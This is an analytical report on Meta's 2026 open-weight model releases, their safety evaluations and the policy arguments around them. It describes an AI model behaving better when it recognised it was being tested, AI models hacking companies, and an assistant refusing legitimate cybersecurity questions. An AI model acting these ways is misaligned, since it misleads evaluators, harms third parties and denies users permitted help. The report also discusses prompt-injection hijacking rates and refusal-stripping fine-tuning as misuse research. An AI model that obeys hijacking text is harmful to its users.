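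Specialist training data on dangerous subjects is also worth withholding. Wallace and colleagues wrote that assembling some of their biology data required more expertise than a novice would probably have, so publishing such data would save an attacker that work. A model version that the developer has deliberately fine-tuned for harm is worth withholding too, as OpenAI did with its altered gpt-oss. There is much less reason to withhold ordinary web text or a description of it.

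In principle, a developer could also remove a dangerous ability from the public version. Tse and colleagues describe a method, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in July 2026, that stores selected abilities in separate modules during training, so the developer can leave a module out of the release. This is the closest research equivalent to opening a model while keeping "some pieces" proprietary, but researchers have so far shown it only at small scale. The ability has to be absent from the published weights, not just switched off. Meta disabled image generation in Chameleon, but outsiders restored it within weeks.

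Training code is less important. OpenAI used its own advanced training software to alter gpt-oss, so access to a leading company's software would probably help an attacker somewhat. But good public tools exist. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) lists support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Muse Spark Open. Withholding training code mainly makes it harder for competitors to copy a company's methods.

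The value of withholding agent software is less clear. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using a browser, which an attacker can easily add. Several other methods of improving the model's hacking results added no more than four percentage points. However, the researchers noted that more elaborate agent software had helped in other studies. Withholding an unusually good system could therefore slow some attackers for a while and protect the developer's business.

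Withholding safety filters mostly hurts careful users. Tse and colleagues add that published filters deter unsophisticated attackers. The main argument for keeping a filter secret is that attackers could practise against it when it also protects a hosted service. A company could solve this by publishing a different filter from the one on its hosted service.

Meta's April 2026 plan was to keep some of its largest models closed and to withhold "some pieces" of others. Keeping those models closed could reduce risk substantially, whatever Meta's motive. Withholding pieces of an otherwise open model would reduce risk much less, unless those pieces were dangerous data or abilities that the public weights did not contain.

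### If similar models are already available

Supporters of open release reply that the marginal risk is low, and their argument is strong. Attackers can already download capable models, many of them Chinese, so withholding a similar one would mainly hurt researchers and the hospitals, small companies and security teams that could run it privately.

There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier hosted ones on 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months before, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than one released seven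 months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and hosted models.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the hosted Claude models. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

A stronger open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon followed. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it jointly. It beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking and helped develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anyone who wanted an unguarded model for hacking therefore already had a good one, and an open Meta model of equal ability would have added little. Meta's own weapons tests suggest the same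 for biology, since an existing open-weight model did almost as well as Muse Spark.

But the reply justifies only matching the best open model, and it gets weaker the further a release goes beyond that. In the same tests, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American hosted models on the hardest hacking tasks. In April 2026, two hosted models had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI did not predict whether open models would catch up with them. A company that published the weights of a model at that level would give attackers something they could not already download.

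Even a few months' delay is valuable if people use it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a short window in which defenders with access to the best hosted systems can prepare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the general gap at four to eight months. A delay of that length would help more against software flaws, which a company can often fix quickly, than against a biological threat, because a vaccine would take far longer to develop and distribute.

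A developer can also rely on the comparison too often. Even Wallace and colleagues, whose results supported releasing gpt-oss, warned that small advances add up and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place, because fine-tuning broke the safeguards of a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as those of Llama 2. This is a fair criticism of companies that sell fine-tuning without checking how customers use it. But a hosting company can inspect the training examples, watch what the altered model does, shut it down or stop offering fine-tuning, none of which a developer can do when someone fine-tunes a private copy.

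Open weights benefit research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how missing data changes a model. AISI says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. Outside researchers can also attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use, which is a more realistic test than sending requests to a hosted service.

Some of this research doesn't need an unrestricted release of the newest model. Developers can give selected researchers access to private weights, and researchers can study many questions on models that are already public. With selected access, however, the developer chooses the researchers and may prefer friendly critics. That is a better reason to involve independent organisations in the choice than to publish a model well ahead of anything attackers can already download.

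## The first open Muse model and the case for openness, August and September 2026

Meta released its first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, four months after Axios reported the plan. Glimmer is a small model for personal computers, and its standard open-source licence has almost none of Llama's restrictions. The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that the main danger from AI is that too few people will control it. His argument supports wide access to AI better than it supports public weights, and the essay gives no rule for deciding which models to open. Three weeks later, Meta launched the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish its weights.

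### Muse Glimmer

Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and accepts text and images. According to the model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta distilled it from Muse Spark and compressed the weights so that it fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory and works offline. Meta built it for agents that carry out tasks such as organising files or writing code. On its developer site, Meta points out that an agent that manages someone's schedule and drafts their replies needs deep access to personal information, which is a good reason to run it privately.

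The model is strong for its size. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, scored it 5 points above Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B and about level with Kimi K2.5, which has 33 times as many parameters. In Meta's own tests, however, Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better on several agent tasks, including operating a computer.

Meta released the full weights, two compressed versions, the part that processes images and a small companion model that speeds up the output. It did not list training code or data among the released parts, and it describes the data only as public material, third-party material and information from its own products and services. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model open source, but it is an open-weight model with an open-source licence and does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI.

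That licence is Apache 2.0, which lacks the Llama 4 licence's user limit, naming rule, European exclusion and list of banned uses. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta describes illegal uses as out of scope in the model card, but under Apache 2.0 it cannot end the licence of someone who uses the model for weapons work, for example, as it could under Llama's terms.

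### The safety evaluation in Glimmer's model card

Meta wrote that Glimmer was not "Frontier AI" under its April 2026 framework, because the model was generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework therefore did not require a review, even though Meta had rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

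Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of these tests. The figures for Muse Spark and Llama 4 Maverick come from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

| Subject of the test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
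| Problems in virology experiments | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 49.7 |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 64.7 | 87.3 |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and "strictly" less capable than larger open-weight ones. The second claim is true of Kimi K3, the only larger model in Meta's comparison, but not of larger open-weight models in general, since Glimmer beat Maverick, which is many times its size, on all three tests. Small models improve quickly, so a rule that treats them as safe because of their size would soon be out of date.

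From these comparisons, Meta inferred that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is close to the condition in Axios' April report that open versions should add no new levels of safety risk. The inference relies on what other models can already do, although Meta had largely removed such comparisons from its framework four months earlier. As further evidence, Meta ran its tests of the obstacles that normally stop an attacker. These also gave a rating of moderate or lower, but Meta did not publish the scores.

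Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control. It reasoned that Glimmer was broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings. The inference is plausible for raw ability, but the earlier review covered a chat assistant on Meta's servers and left out malicious fine-tuning. Anyone can fine-tune Glimmer, connect it to tools and run it unobserved. Meta does not describe testing a version altered for harm, although its framework calls for such tests when Meta reviews an open frontier model.

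Glimmer's users may face a more immediate risk from the agent itself. In a test of hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, 28.4 per cent of attacks on Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6 per cent for Gemma and 40.3 per cent for Qwen. In a test of whether an agent shares personal information inappropriately, Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for Gemma and 53.4 per cent for Qwen. These rates are high for software with access to someone's messages and files. Meta recommends adding guardrails and asking a person to confirm irreversible actions, but users have to set these up themselves.

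Glimmer's release was an easy test of Meta's plan because it probably added little to the risk from misuse. People could already download Gemma, Qwen and the much stronger Kimi K3.

### The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open the weights of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. At the time, people could use the model only through Meta. Meta published the weights more than nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch identifies as version 1.2.

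The promise went further than some observers had expected, including M.G. Siegler, who had predicted in April that Meta would keep its best models closed and release smaller, weaker ones. Glimmer fitted that prediction, but Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's flagship when the company made the promise.

In July, Meta had rated version 1.1, without its safeguards, as high-risk for both weapons and cyberattacks, and some of those safeguards would not protect a downloaded copy. Meta's framework therefore required the company to show that an open version of 1.2 posed no more than a moderate risk, even if attackers retrained it. Neither Zuckerberg's essay nor Axios' report of the promise mentioned such a finding.

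### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, begins by criticising how other companies think about safety, whereas his 2024 letter on open-source AI was largely a business case. He wrote that these companies hope to build one superintelligence that benefits everyone, but people have conflicting values, so any single system would have to favour some over others. He concluded that safety must come from a balance of power, in which many people and institutions have capable AI and keep one another in check.

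He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he expected courts to be fairer than they are now. He argued similarly that a lone owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, while widespread access would let everyone find and fix their own weaknesses.

The lawyer example works because the two sides' advantages cancel out. Cybersecurity is less balanced, since an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Zuckerberg partly accepted this by proposing that AI companies help the government secure critical infrastructure and give it early versions of new models before training ends.

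Some practical evidence also supports his view. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, said a rogue OpenAI model had hacked it. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Meta's own assistant had the same fault in April, refusing up to 30 per cent of legitimate cybersecurity questions. A developer could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted hosted model, but the defenders would then depend on the developer's approval during an emergency.

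The argument is weakest on biological weapons, where one person's access to AI does little to offset another's. Zuckerberg sensibly proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. He also wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and that society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That could work for a hosted model, which Meta can change or withdraw, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

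On loss of control, Zuckerberg again relied on competition, this time between many AI agents that serve different people. He argued that people will not adopt agents they do not trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved the problem of aligning them with their users. This does not follow, because an agent can be reliable in daily use and still behave badly in a rare situation with much more at stake. Muse Spark also tended to behave better on some tests when it recognised that it was being tested, which is a reason to doubt his conclusion.

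Zuckerberg's remedy was to devote a large majority of computing to goals that people choose. But he also suggested that an AI that improves itself could get 100 or more times as much intelligence from the same amount of power. A system that much more efficient than all others would need only about 1 per cent of the world's computing power to match everything else combined. Controlling the majority would therefore protect people only if the same improvements quickly reached the AI working for them. Zuckerberg hoped that several companies would reach this point at about the same time, but he did not explain what would happen if one got there first.

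### What he asked of the government

Zuckerberg wanted American companies to lead in open models, where Chinese companies were ahead. His main requests were:

- fewer restrictions on the data American companies may use for training;
- continued freedom to use distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe";
- no ban on foreign open models;
- continued controls on exports of AI chips;
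- no policy that delays American releases, even by a month, if it would let foreign models get ahead.

He did not name the data restrictions he wanted to remove, which makes that request hard to assess. His position on distillation conflicted with that of the Trump administration, which had promised to stop Chinese companies from using it to copy American models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). His position was also a change for Meta, which had banned the practice in its Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences.

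Freer distillation would help Meta as well as small developers. According to Bloomberg's sources, Meta had used several other companies' models while training the first Muse Spark. Freer distillation would also make withholding weights a weaker safeguard, because a competitor could use a hosted model's answers to train an open model with some of the same abilities.

### The role of Meta's directors

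Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence. He said Meta's independent directors would have to approve the company's safety standards for releases and would check each new model against them.

This could be a substantial improvement. Under the April framework, the board oversaw compliance only in general, and Wang approved releases from his own lab. Directors who do not work for Meta have less reason to rush a launch.

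But the essay leaves out details that would determine how much power the directors have. Zuckerberg did not specify whether they would review a model before or after its release, whether they could block it, or whether they would have their own technical advisers. He also did not promise to publish the criteria. He acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, so directors who opposed him on a release would depend on his votes to keep their seats. Glimmer's model card, published the same month, mentions an assessment by Meta's preparedness team but no review by the board.

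### How the argument fits Meta's own models

Zuckerberg wrote that, in terms of balance, the "most dangerous scenario" would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. When he published this, Meta had not released the weights of any version of Muse Spark.

Zuckerberg was not necessarily contradicting himself. He may have meant models that only a company's own staff can use, whereas Meta had given the public access to Muse Spark through its app and API. He also promised only "some" open models. In July, before the essay, the software engineer Addy Osmani had offered a fair defence of Meta, writing that competition, safety and regulation gave it reasons to be cautious about opening a frontier model. He still hoped Meta would reconsider.

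If hosted access is enough, however, the argument does not require Meta to publish any weights. A balance of power based on hosted agents would also be fragile, since the company that runs them can change their behaviour, raise the price or cut people off. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* makes this objection: "But access is not power." Public weights answer it much better because nobody can take them back. But that also makes a dangerous release impossible to correct, and Zuckerberg never weighed this risk against the benefit.

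Zuckerberg also promised a fully private mode for hosted agents, in which even Meta could not see what people did. This would protect users from Meta and from governments, but it would also prevent Meta from watching for repeated attempts at misuse. Training and automatic filters could still block some requests. Zuckerberg also wanted AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but he did not explain how they would do this in private mode.

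### Critics and supporters

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, rejected the premise that anyone could control superintelligence. He pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). His objection is central to the disagreement because a large number of AI systems may well balance one another if people can reliably direct their own, but if they can't, wider distribution produces more systems that nobody controls. Zuckerberg mostly assumed that control was possible, so his essay is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it.

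Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him about open-source AI. Lane thought shared access would help protect voting and benefits systems from hackers. But he wanted as much competition as possible, and said that if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit. This is a good correction to the essay, because an open model can also concentrate power in its supplier, though the Apache 2.0 license makes it easier for users to leave.

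Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called the release of Glimmer's weights a great step, according to 凤凰网's *小扎高调开战闭源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Other critics focused on Meta's interests. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* identified an important omission, because Meta makes most of its money from advertising and Zuckerberg promised agents that would serve users' goals rather than the company's. In *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, the writer Josh Bernoff argued that a leading company wants to restrict access to paying customers, while a "laggard like Meta" favours openness to improve its position. Bernoff's argument suggests that Meta would become less open as it caught up, though it does not make Zuckerberg's argument wrong.

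### Muse Spark 1.3

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September as a hosted model. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Wang told Bloomberg the model was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every current Chinese model. Artificial Analysis gave it 62 points on its general index, behind only two Anthropic models.

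That score was for the model's "max" reasoning setting, which most customers could not yet use, though selected partners had a preview. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it would make the setting available after "additional safety testing". Meta chose to delay this part of its release three weeks after Zuckerberg had warned against policies that delayed American releases.

Constantin reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish 1.3's weights but still planned to publish those of 1.2. This is hard to explain by a size limit, which Axios' April phrase "some of the largest new models" might suggest. Meta already knew how large 1.3 was, so a fixed limit would have settled the question. The model it still planned to open was also large, with 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer and twice as many as the largest Llama it had released.

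A rule based on relative capability fits better, though the reasoning depends on which models Meta compared 1.3 with. If Meta compared it with its own models, it would keep 1.3 closed because 1.3 was the strongest, and could open 1.2 because 1.2 no longer was. If Meta compared it with models people could already download, Wang's claim about Chinese models would be a reason to wait, since publishing 1.3's weights would give attackers something new. Either way, 1.3 could become eligible for release unchanged, once Meta built a better model in the first case or a rival published an equal one in the second.

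Relative capability is also a rough measure of competitive value, so the same pattern would appear if Meta wanted to sell its best model for a few months before giving it away. Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". Bernoff's explanation therefore fits the delay as well as a cautious safety policy does. Meta may also not have finished testing what attackers could do with the weights. A published risk rating for an open version of 1.3 would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

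## Muse Spark Open released and Muse Wonder kept closed, October 2026 onward

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, the first large Muse model that outsiders could download. Three days earlier it had launched Muse Wonder, a larger and stronger model that people can use only through Meta's own services. The two launches fit the outline of the April plan. Meta reported that the open model had met its safety thresholds, but did not explain in its announcement how the model could meet them without the filters and monitoring that protected the hosted versions. The licence restricts commercial use, so the much smaller Muse Glimmer more closely matches the open-source release that Axios' sources had described.

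### What Meta published

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion of them, about 5 per cent, for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta built it mainly for programming and agents. According to PyTorch, Meta trained it to browse the web, operate computers and phones, and divide large jobs among sub-agents.

The table compares the release with the usual parts of a model. "Not listed" means Meta did not include the part in its announcement.

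| Part | Did Meta publish it? |
|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes, as a model definition in TorchTitan, a public training program |
| Inference code | Yes, through public programs such as SGLang, with code that Meta wrote to speed the model up |
| Fine-tuning code | Yes, through TorchTitan |
| Code for the original training | Not listed |
| Training data | Not listed |
| Safety filters | Not listed |
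| Agent software | Not listed; Meta ran its demonstrations with Muse Code, its own programming product |
| Full evaluation report | Promised "soon" |

SiliconANGLE had guessed in April that the open versions might lack some of the expert networks or skip some training steps. PyTorch's account contradicts the guess about training, because the open model had more training than the hosted one. The account also gives no sign that Meta removed any part of the network.

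People can download the weights from Hugging Face and from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools, describes the Hugging Face copy as gated, so users must accept conditions or request access first. This gives Meta a record of who has agreed to its terms, which it lacked when people shared the leaked LLaMA 1. The gate does not control what happens to the weights after download. On release day, Unsloth, an outside software company, already offered a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, with Meta's licence attached.

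### How it differs from the hosted models

Muse Spark Open is a modified version of the hosted Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's engineers wrote on the PyTorch site that they had given it further safety training to make it more resistant to misuse when people run it without a hosted service's protections. Mixpeek points out that the weights behind Meta's API remain closed. A safety result for either version therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

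PyTorch also discloses that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta launched in September and had not decided whether to open. A base model is the network after the first and longest phase of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse requests. The two models differ only in that later training.

This rules out size as the reason Meta opened one model and not the other. It also means outsiders have most of what went into 1.3. They don't need to build the underlying network, but they would still have to reproduce Meta's later training, which is difficult.

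The shared base also creates a risk for the hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that attackers could practise on an open-weight model and then use what worked against a similar closed one, and two models with the same base are very similar. Some attacks on Muse Spark Open will fail on 1.3, which has different later training and runs behind Meta's filters, but attackers can now search for attacks on the open model without Meta noticing.

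Finally, because Muse Spark Open shares a base with Meta's hosted models, Meta probably did not use the most durable safeguard for open weights, which is to train a separate model without dangerous material. If Meta filtered out such material, it must have done so for the hosted models too. Otherwise, Muse Spark Open depends on safety training added at the end, which is the safeguard that fine-tuning removes most easily.

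### Running and altering a private copy

Meta advertises that the model runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Each can have 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use, or 1,024 GB for the pair. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights need 816 GB and fit. (At two bytes per parameter, a common format, they would need 1,632 GB and would not.)

For each token, the computers read only the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 GB. Their memory can deliver 1.2 TB a second, so if the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. An agent left running for ten hours could write about a million tokens. In Meta's demonstrations, the model ran entirely on these machines while it fixed bugs in an iPhone app and operated professional video-editing software from start to finish.

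Tse and colleagues argued that the weights of the largest models are mainly useful to well-funded groups because they are so demanding to run. Muse Spark Open weakens that argument because it can run on two high-end desktops, which most hobbyists can't afford but a small company or a criminal gang can. No hosting company would see what the model was doing.

Fine-tuning takes more memory. Changing every parameter by the usual method requires around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 13 TB for this model, which would mean renting some 160 high-end chips with 80 GB each. A method called LoRA needs far less memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. TorchTitan supports it. Meta encourages developers to customise the model this way, and customisation is one of the main benefits of open weights, but the same software could also train the model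 to stop refusing requests.

Seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered the model through their own APIs from the first day, so many users will never handle the weights. Meta did not mention requiring these companies to add filters or ban abusive customers.

### The safety review

Meta gave safety three short paragraphs in its announcement. It wrote that open weights carry "their own considerations" and that it had trained the model further for that reason. Meta said the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It had also evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It put detailed results in the model card.

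The announcement thus reports a pass but no risk rating, before or after safeguards. This matters because in July Meta had relied on "multi-layered mitigations" to approve Muse Spark 1.1, which might otherwise have been high-risk for both weapons and cyberattacks. Version 1.2 was newer and so probably at least as capable, but a downloaded copy lacks most of those mitigations.

Meta could have reached a pass in several ways:

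- The extra safety training might withstand fine-tuning. This would be a notable scientific result, since fine-tuning has usually defeated such safeguards quickly. Meta would have had every reason to advertise it. PyTorch's wording is more modest and concerns use without guardrails, which is a different problem from deliberate retraining.
- Closer testing might have ruled out dangers that Meta could not rule out in July. This is plausible for hacking, because version 1.1 almost never completed a full attack. It is harder to believe for biology, in which Meta had rated even the first Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards.
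- The new framework might set a different limit, or compare a model with others that people can already download. Meta had used such comparisons to justify releasing Glimmer in August.

The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to test a copy of the model trained to stop refusing. Meta's April framework called for such a test before an open release, but Meta did not mention one in its October announcement. A high refusal rate from the unaltered model would be much less informative, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed.

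The release plausibly did not add much risk. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States but did not claim that it beat the best Chinese ones. In August, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models as getting "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 is at least as good at hacking and biology, an attacker gains little from also having Meta's model.

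That condition is still unconfirmed, because Meta's claim concerns general ability, and a model can be weaker than another overall but better at one dangerous task. The British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3's hacking ability could settle the question for hacking by running the same tests on Muse Spark Open, ideally on a fine-tuned copy.

The promised full report is also less useful the later it comes, because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if the report reveals a serious problem.

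### The framework's third name

The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework is the third name Meta has given its safety rules. Meta was already using it six months after the April version, which Meta had promised to review at least once a year.

In its October announcement, Meta refers readers to one post, *Developing Capable Models Responsibly*, for both the framework and the special considerations of open weights. Meta had stressed in April that the same standards applied to open and closed models, but in October it emphasized that open weights needed something extra. These positions are compatible because the April framework already called for tougher tests of open models.

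The meaning of "met the thresholds" depends on whether Meta kept the April limit on remaining risk, the fine-tuning tests for open models and the baseline that left out rivals' AI. If Meta relaxed any of these, a pass in October would be weaker evidence of safety than a pass in April. The new name alone is not evidence that Meta relaxed them, and California's SB 53 would require Meta to publish and justify such a change.

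Under the April rules, Meta could not have exempted Muse Spark Open as it did Glimmer, which it classed as less capable than a frontier model. The rules covered any model at least as advanced as one Meta had found dangerous without safeguards, and Meta had found Muse Spark 1.1 dangerous without them.

### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open comes with a new licence, the Muse Model License. Meta describes it as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free".

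The word "many" suggests a tighter licence than Llama 4's, which excluded only the very largest companies and those based in the EU. If Meta had just kept Llama's user limit, it could have written "almost all".

Meta has a commercial reason to be stricter, because it now sells access to Muse models and hosting companies with the weights could undercut it. Restricting commercial use lets Meta charge those companies or turn them away. The restriction has little to do with safety, since criminals would not apply for a commercial licence.

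A licence that gives some businesses fewer rights than others does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, for the same reason that Llama's user limit did not. Meta called Muse Spark Open an open-weight model throughout its announcement, but its engineers mistakenly called it "a top open source choice for safety" on the PyTorch site.

Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, presented the release as a change of direction. The title is right about the conditions, but "reversing" overstates the change, because Meta had hoped since April to open later versions and had launched a closed flagship that same week.

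### What the release means under EU and Californian law

Meta would probably lose the EU's exemption for open-source models because of the commercial terms. These appear to either limit the size of companies that can use the model or require a separate licence for some commercial uses, and the European Commission accepts neither restriction.

The exemption may be out of reach in any case, because it does not cover models with systemic risk. The EU presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. Meta did not disclose the figure in its announcement, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate:

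operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 42 billion active parameters, Muse Spark Open would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Stanford CRFM records that Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. Muse Spark Open would be almost exactly at the threshold if Meta used as much data as for Scout, and a little more than halfway there if it used Maverick's amount. Reinforcement learning and other later training add to this total, so the model is probably above the threshold.

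California's threshold is ten times higher. Reaching it in the first phase of training alone would take about 400 trillion tokens, far more than Meta used for any Llama 4 model it released. Muse Spark Open may therefore be exempt from the state's requirement to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, even though it is the most capable open-weight model any American company has released. In that case, outsiders' main reason to expect a full report would be Meta's own promises.

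### Muse Wonder

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the launch post of 12 October, describes two hosted models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained them at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and calls them its most capable models yet. Outside developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and Muse Code from launch. Muse Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta planned to bring Muse Wonder to its consumer app, Muse, starting with the app's subscribers.

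Willison (2026) thought these might be Meta's first models in the same class as Anthropic's Claude Fable. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder, at its highest reasoning setting, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Meta emphasises two abilities in Muse Wonder. With "Active Memory", the model remembers what it has learned about a user and brings it up when relevant. With "Active Focus", it keeps working on a difficult goal and tries other approaches when something blocks it. Meta says the model also checks with the user before it takes important actions. This check is a safeguard because persistence also makes an agent more effective when it has misunderstood its task or is working for a criminal. Meta can maintain the check while Muse Wonder stays hosted, but someone with the weights could train it away without removing the persistence.

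Meta also reported an experiment that bears on safety, though it presented the result as a selling point. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had focused on late in training and on tasks it had not. Both models improved on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more time to reason. But Muse Wonder Full did better on them than its scores on the familiar tasks would predict, given how the two sets of scores were related for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributed this to Muse Wonder's larger and stronger base model.

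If that is right, the larger model is harder to review. A safety test covers a fixed list of dangerous tasks, and reviewers use the results to estimate what the model could do in other situations. A model that does unusually well on tasks nobody prepared it for could be more dangerous than they estimate. The evidence comes from one pair of models and from tasks Meta chose, so it is only suggestive. Still, this is a better argument for keeping Muse Wonder's weights private than any Meta is known to have given.

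*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not disclosed on launch day whether it would publish the model's weights. Nine days later, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wanted to keep the model proprietary. Wang had explained that the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons.

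Those reasons are vague. "Security" could refer to misuse by the public, to rivals or to hostile states. "Performance" might mean that a large model runs best on Meta's own machines, or that Meta does not want to give away its lead. Only misuse would be a safety reason under Meta's frameworks, and even then Wang was describing a general practice, not a test result. A rule about the "most advanced" models would also let Meta open Muse Wonder once it had a better model, even if it had learned nothing new about Muse Wonder's risks.

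Meta published a model card with the launch and did the same for Muse Spark Open three days later. That was an improvement on April, when outsiders waited almost three weeks for the safety report on the first Muse Spark.

Muse Wonder has a larger base model than Muse Spark 1.3, so it almost certainly exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it does, Meta would owe the EU much the same documents whether or not it released the weights. Constantin's claim that the decision about the weights would determine how Meta files in Europe is therefore doubtful.

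### The April plan against events

Axios' report of 6 April contained three main claims that later events can test.

| Claim in April | What Meta did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta would eventually offer versions of its new models under an open-source licence | Released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 after 18 weeks, and Muse Spark Open under its own licence after 27 weeks | Correct for Glimmer; only loosely correct for Muse Spark Open |
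| Meta would first ensure that these versions added no new levels of safety risk | Rated Glimmer moderate or lower; announced that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds | Meta did check both, but used a different standard in its public statements |
| Meta would keep some pieces and some of its largest models proprietary | Did not list training code or data for either model; kept Muse Wonder hosted | Correct so far |

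Some of these predictions were easy to get right. A plan to open something "eventually" can hardly be proven wrong within a year, and almost every developer of open-weight models withholds something, usually the training data. The claim about the largest models was riskier, because Meta could have opened nothing, or its whole range, as it nearly did with Llama. That claim proved correct within about six months.

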